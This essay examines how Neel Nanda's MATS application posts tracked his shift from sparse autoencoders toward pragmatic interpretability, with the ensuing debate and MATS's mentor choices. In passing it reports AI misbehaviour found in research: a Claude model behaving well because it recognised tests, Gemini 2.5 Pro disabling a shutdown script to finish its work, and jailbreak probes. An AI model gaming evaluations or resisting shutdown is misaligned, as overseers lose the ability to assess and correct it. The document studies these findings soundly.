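Several papers by Nanda's fellows answer questions on his February 2025 list, but the list did not prompt all of them. Kantamneni and colleagues' paper on sparse autoencoders came out too soon for the list to have prompted it. Minder and Dumas had already trained crosscoders, and Nanda recommended their code in the list, so in model diffing the fellows also influenced the list.

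The work on reasoning models is a better candidate for a post's influence. It came later, and Bogdan, Macar and colleagues' experiments are close to the question Nanda had asked about regenerating a chain of thought. But Nanda supervised that work and could have suggested the same experiments in a meeting without ever publishing a list. Reasoning models were also new and important in early 2025, so plenty of researchers would have studied them without his encouragement.

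Mentors also select people who already share their interests. MATS lists research or competency relevant to the chosen stream among the marks of the strongest candidates. There are some figures in *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions data that deserves caution for that reason. One part of it, *Stream–applicant matching*, describes how MATS scored empirical applicants for summer 2026:

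total = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The research-skills score made up half of an applicant's total. MATS multiplied it by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they had chosen, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. Of the 108 people who accepted offers, 37% went to their first-choice stream and 61% to one of their top three. This would be expected if applicants and mentors with similar interests find each other, although applicants may rank a stream highly as much for its prestige as for its subject.

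Nanda's process seems to select differently. According to *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, the general admissions data for summer 2026 included 23 people he had trained. Thirteen of them (57%) were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 19% of all empirical applicants who reached the final stage. Eight of the 13 had scored too low to pass the central evaluation. This suggests that he was finding people whom that evaluation would have excluded, which fits his aim of judging people by their work. The rankings may include Nanda's own, so they don't show that other mentors agreed with him. He may also be selecting for shared interests, because the work he judges is on a problem the applicant chose.

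Fellows could evidently move to a topic outside the posts when something more interesting came along, as happened with emergent misalignment. In February 2025, after Nanda had posted his list, researchers reported that a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful and extreme answers on unrelated subjects. The phenomenon isn't in *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*, and applicants had little time to read about it before the deadline on February 28. By August, Nanda was citing work that helped explain it as a highlight of that round's cohort, and *MIT Technology Review* had interviewed fellows about it.

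The list may still have had an effect. Nanda had asked what happens to a model during fine-tuning, and wanted people to study safety-relevant behaviour directly. Emergent misalignment fits both, and someone drawn to the stream by its work on model diffing would have been well prepared to study it. Whether it counts as a match depends on whether one compares papers with the list's specific questions or with its broad areas, and anyone counting matches should choose between these before looking at the papers.

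An experiment could settle the causal question, at least for applications. Nanda could show each applicant a random half of his suggested problems and record what they chose. The effect of listing a problem would be the share of applicants who chose it among those who saw it, minus the share among those who didn't. If 10% of 200 applicants who saw a problem chose it, and 5% of 200 who didn't see it chose it, the difference would be hard to tell from chance, so he would need to pool the results for many problems. Applicants might also share their lists, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

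An easier option would be to compare the topics of applications before and after Nanda revised his list in 2025, and to check whether applications to other interpretability streams shifted the same way over the same months. He would need to include rejected applications and, ideally, ask applicants when they first had their idea. Following admitted applicants through the sprint and the paper would show how often they kept the problem they started with.

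Nanda presumably has many of the write-ups this would require. He has shared some with applicants as examples, but only successful ones, so they don't show which problems the other applicants chose. *MATS fellow selection* covers five cohorts, but its main findings concern test scores, references and mentors' evaluations, not which problems people proposed. No public dataset seems to link what applicants read to what they chose.

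## What successive posts show about priorities in interpretability

Nanda has published his research interests often enough to show how they changed. In *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, he defined the field as reverse-engineering neural networks, and many of his problems concerned tiny ones, such as working out how a single-layer network adds five-digit numbers. On 19 July 2024 he added a note saying that he no longer recommended the list. He singled out sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a gap in it and called them one of the more interesting areas of the time. In April 2024, his interpretability team at Google DeepMind had already given its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

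In *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About* (February 2025), Nanda wrote that SAE projects had been his main interest in previous rounds. He now thought SAEs "unlikely to be a silver bullet" and expected to supervise a wider mix of projects, though he was still happy to take SAE ones. In his August 2025 call, he was fairly pessimistic about ambitious interpretability, meaning the complete reverse-engineering of a model. He preferred model biology, which studies a model's high-level, qualitative properties, and applied interpretability, which has to do something demonstrably useful. He would still consider basic science, but he had raised the bar for it. On his 2026 MATS stream page, he keeps this outlook and doesn't mention SAEs.

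Nanda therefore changed his mind about both a technique and an aim. But a researcher can lose confidence in SAEs and still hope to reverse-engineer a model completely, as Lee Sharkey does.

### How early a signal the posts gave

In the December 2025 version of his MATS mentor page, Nanda dates his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024, about when he added the note recommending SAEs. He could have found SAEs interesting without expecting them to lead to complete understanding, but the note contains no hint of his growing doubts.

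Nanda may remember the date as more clear-cut than it was, though his other recollections fit. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, he said he had learned little in the first half of 2024, when his team was trying to improve SAEs' scores on mediocre metrics. He said this changed when they began asking what they could do with SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2024), presented at a workshop later in 2024, set out to assess how well the technique worked and what its biggest problems were.

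So applicants waited about a year for a plain statement of his pessimism. The February list only hinted at it, with questions such as whether circuits (sets of parts inside a model that together produce some behaviour) are real. The posts still came before his team's published explanations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the team's doubts about SAEs in March 2025, and Nanda, Smith and other members described the wider change of approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that December.

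| Date | Nanda's text | What he favoured | His team's fuller account |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Note on *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* | SAEs, among other areas | April 2024, three months before |
| February 2025 | *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About* | A wider mix, with fewer SAE projects | March 2025, the month after |
| August 2025 | Call for applications | Model biology and applied work | December 2025, four months after |
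| 2026 | Stream page from MATS | Safety problems first, with whatever method works | December 2025, before |

The February list was also a good guide to the team's plans. In March, Smith and colleagues said they meant to explore model diffing, reasoning models, and models that researchers train to deceive in order to study them. The first two had been areas on Nanda's list. But applications closed before the March post appeared, so applicants had to take his view of SAEs largely on trust. The August post was less clearly ahead of Nanda's other statements, because he had already discussed his change of mind in the interview that Wiblin recorded in July.

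### The negative results of March 2025

Smith and colleagues wanted to test SAEs on a task that mattered to people outside interpretability and should suit the technique. The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B. Some requests included a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. Others only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from the training data.

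They found that an ordinary probe did almost perfectly on the new data, with an AUC of 0.999, although they had expected probes using only a few SAE latents to do better. A probe that used a single latent couldn't even fit the training set. One with about 20 latents could, and it also did well on similar examples, but it was distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

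The team also fitted ordinary probes to the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These probes scored 0.048 lower on the new data than probes on the original activations, or 0.039 lower when the SAEs were trained on chat data. The reconstructions had evidently lost some of the relevant information.

An SAE latent that responded to question marks did help the team notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. Fixing this improved the data for both kinds of probe, so the final scores somewhat understate what the SAEs contributed.

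Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment didn't test what the team said it did. He thought it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't really a claim about SAEs. He argued that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly into human concepts might not produce better probes. Nanda replied that if usefulness is the justification for SAEs, they should work on tasks like this one. He would have accepted a slightly worse score, but such a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs weren't finding the right concepts.

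Marks has a good point about this experiment taken alone, and Smith and colleagues became less sure that even an ideal SAE should win. His objection is weaker against the team's decision to put SAEs aside, because they had also considered other groups' failures with SAEs in steering and unlearning, and the shortage of convincing successes. They concluded that the field had probably over-invested in SAEs, but they still expected the technique to be useful for some things, especially investigating behaviour that nobody can explain.

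### The pragmatic turn

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extends these doubts from SAEs to the aim of complete reverse-engineering. The team was disappointed with the results of ambitious work, including its own. SAEs still left a significant part of models' activations unexplained, with no sign that this error would disappear. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts can compensate, which makes the results harder to interpret. Newer models also reason at length, use tools and sometimes behave in worrying ways, so many older methods are hard to apply, but there is more worth studying.

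One of the team's main examples comes from Anthropic, whose tests unexpectedly found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this simple method.

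In an example from the team's work, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine the model's internals.

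The team advises researchers to choose a goal that matters for safety, find a task on current models that tracks progress toward it, and try the simplest methods first. Researchers can also explore without a task in mind, but only for a limited time (the team aims for two weeks). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector could do well on a test by catching only models that openly write about lying. The team wants a stronger justification for work on toy models and small language models such as GPT-2 Small, which many of Nanda's 200 problems involved.

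Several of the team's examples are MATS projects. In one, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared the predictions of a reasoning model and its base model token by token, which Nanda had suggested in February as an easy way to start model diffing. The large differences were mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". The base model was decent at backtracking once the "Wait" was there, so the ability it lacked seemed to be recognizing when to backtrack. Results like this one from fellows may have influenced the priorities described to later applicants.

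### The case for ambitious interpretability

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that same month. He argues that complete understanding would help most when a model's behaviour fits more than one explanation, for example when the model may be scheming. It should also last longer, because a fix that works for unknown reasons may fail on a future model without warning, while researchers who know why it works have a better chance of predicting the failure.

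Gao points to rapid progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. His team can now explain roughly as complex a behaviour with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret instead of analysing an existing one. Gao acknowledges this but guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models.

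Gao also thinks ambitious interpretability work has good ways to measure progress. For instance, researchers can disable everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the model still does the task. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests they can devise. He sees this as room for improvement, though a pragmatist could take it as a reason to work on something else.

One reader replied that full understanding is impossible because no human could keep every detail of a large model in mind. If the goal is only a more reliable approximation, the reader saw little reason to call it ambitious. Another defended ambitious work, arguing that when developers act on a warning signal, they give models an incentive to hide whatever triggers it. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade. This seems the best argument for continuing ambitious work even if pragmatic methods do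 better now, because their current success doesn't show that they would still work once models had that incentive.

Critics also doubt that researchers can choose important problems the way the pragmatists recommend. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important breakthroughs rarely have a clear route to impact in advance, citing Newton and Darwin. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, from 2026, adds that judging work by its scores on tasks favours work that beats the baseline over work that produces understanding. Nanda's team does allow two weeks for following curiosity, but that is short for the kind of science these critics have in mind.

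Results from 2026 have given the ambitious side some encouragement. Sharkey's team at the company Goodfire uses parameter decomposition, which breaks down a model's weights instead of its activations. According to MATS, the team has used it to identify circuits and computations spread over several attention heads. The method has also resolved feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several latents. Sharkey still sees gaps in the method and isn't confident that it gives the right type of description. The work also has a long way to go, as the January 2026 post *AlgZoo* presented models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that were still uninterpreted.

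### Whose priorities the posts show

Arthur Conmy's stream has a similar outlook to Nanda's. MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page lists reasoning models, strange behaviour in ordinary models, and models trained to misbehave as promising areas, and he wants to compare interpretability methods with baselines. The similarity is weak evidence of a wider change, because Conmy was Nanda's fellow, then worked for him at Google DeepMind, and helped write the March 2025 results. MATS now lists him at Anthropic.

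Conmy's profile still mentions a particular interest in SAEs, but on his own website he described mechanistic interpretability as something he had done previously and said he worked on post-training, the later stages of training a model. The website was last updated in June 2026, when he was still at Google DeepMind. Because a biography can mislead in this way, applicants should probably give more weight to the areas a mentor lists for fellows.

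Sharkey, another mentor, agrees that SAEs have serious problems, but he has responded by looking for a better way to reverse-engineer models. In an earlier round, MATS said he wanted projects to draw on stochastic parameter decomposition, one version of his method. His 2026 page adds other ideas about how to describe a network's computations, but the aim is the same.

MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* page offers projects in singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how models learn. Gao counts it among the promising ambitious directions. The research organisation Transluce is closer to applied work. On MATS's *Transluce* page, it seeks fellows to build AI-backed tools for studying problems such as sycophancy and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. These streams suggest that Nanda's turn was influential but far from universal.

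Work on SAEs also continues. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Sparse Coding* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers work on the family of methods that includes SAEs. Nanda co-authored some of the papers it lists, which fits his view that SAEs remain a useful tool. Without an earlier estimate made in the same way, though, it is unclear whether the number of researchers is falling. The boundaries between agendas are also loose. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) treats the pragmatic approach as a separate agenda and names Sharkey among the people associated with it, despite the aim of his stream.

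### MATS's own choices

MATS chooses the mentors, so it also decides how much interpretability applicants see. In winter 2023–24, interpretability made up 44% of fellows' research. In its May 2024 retrospective on that cohort, MATS said it planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and to create an advisory board for choosing mentors. For summer 2024, it intended to reduce interpretability to 35% and raise oversight and control from 17% to 27%. Interpretability was still the largest area, and it attracted the most interest from applicants and prospective mentors.

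For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take only 80. Twelve advisers rated the applicants, concentrating on the areas they knew. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, then chose some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. About 40 became mentors, and interpretability researchers made up a smaller share of them than of the applicants. MATS says it reduced interpretability deliberately.

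MATS was therefore cutting back on interpretability before Nanda told applicants about his doubts. A fall in the number of interpretability streams over this period isn't good evidence that interpretability researchers had changed their minds, since many more of them wanted to mentor than MATS accepted. Comparing tracks doesn't help much either, because interpretability had its own track in winter 2024–25, but in 2026 MATS groups it with control, evaluations and other work in an empirical track defined by its methods.

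Following the same mentor from round to round avoids most of these problems, but it leaves out mentors whom MATS stops selecting, and their priorities may differ the most from those of MATS's advisers.
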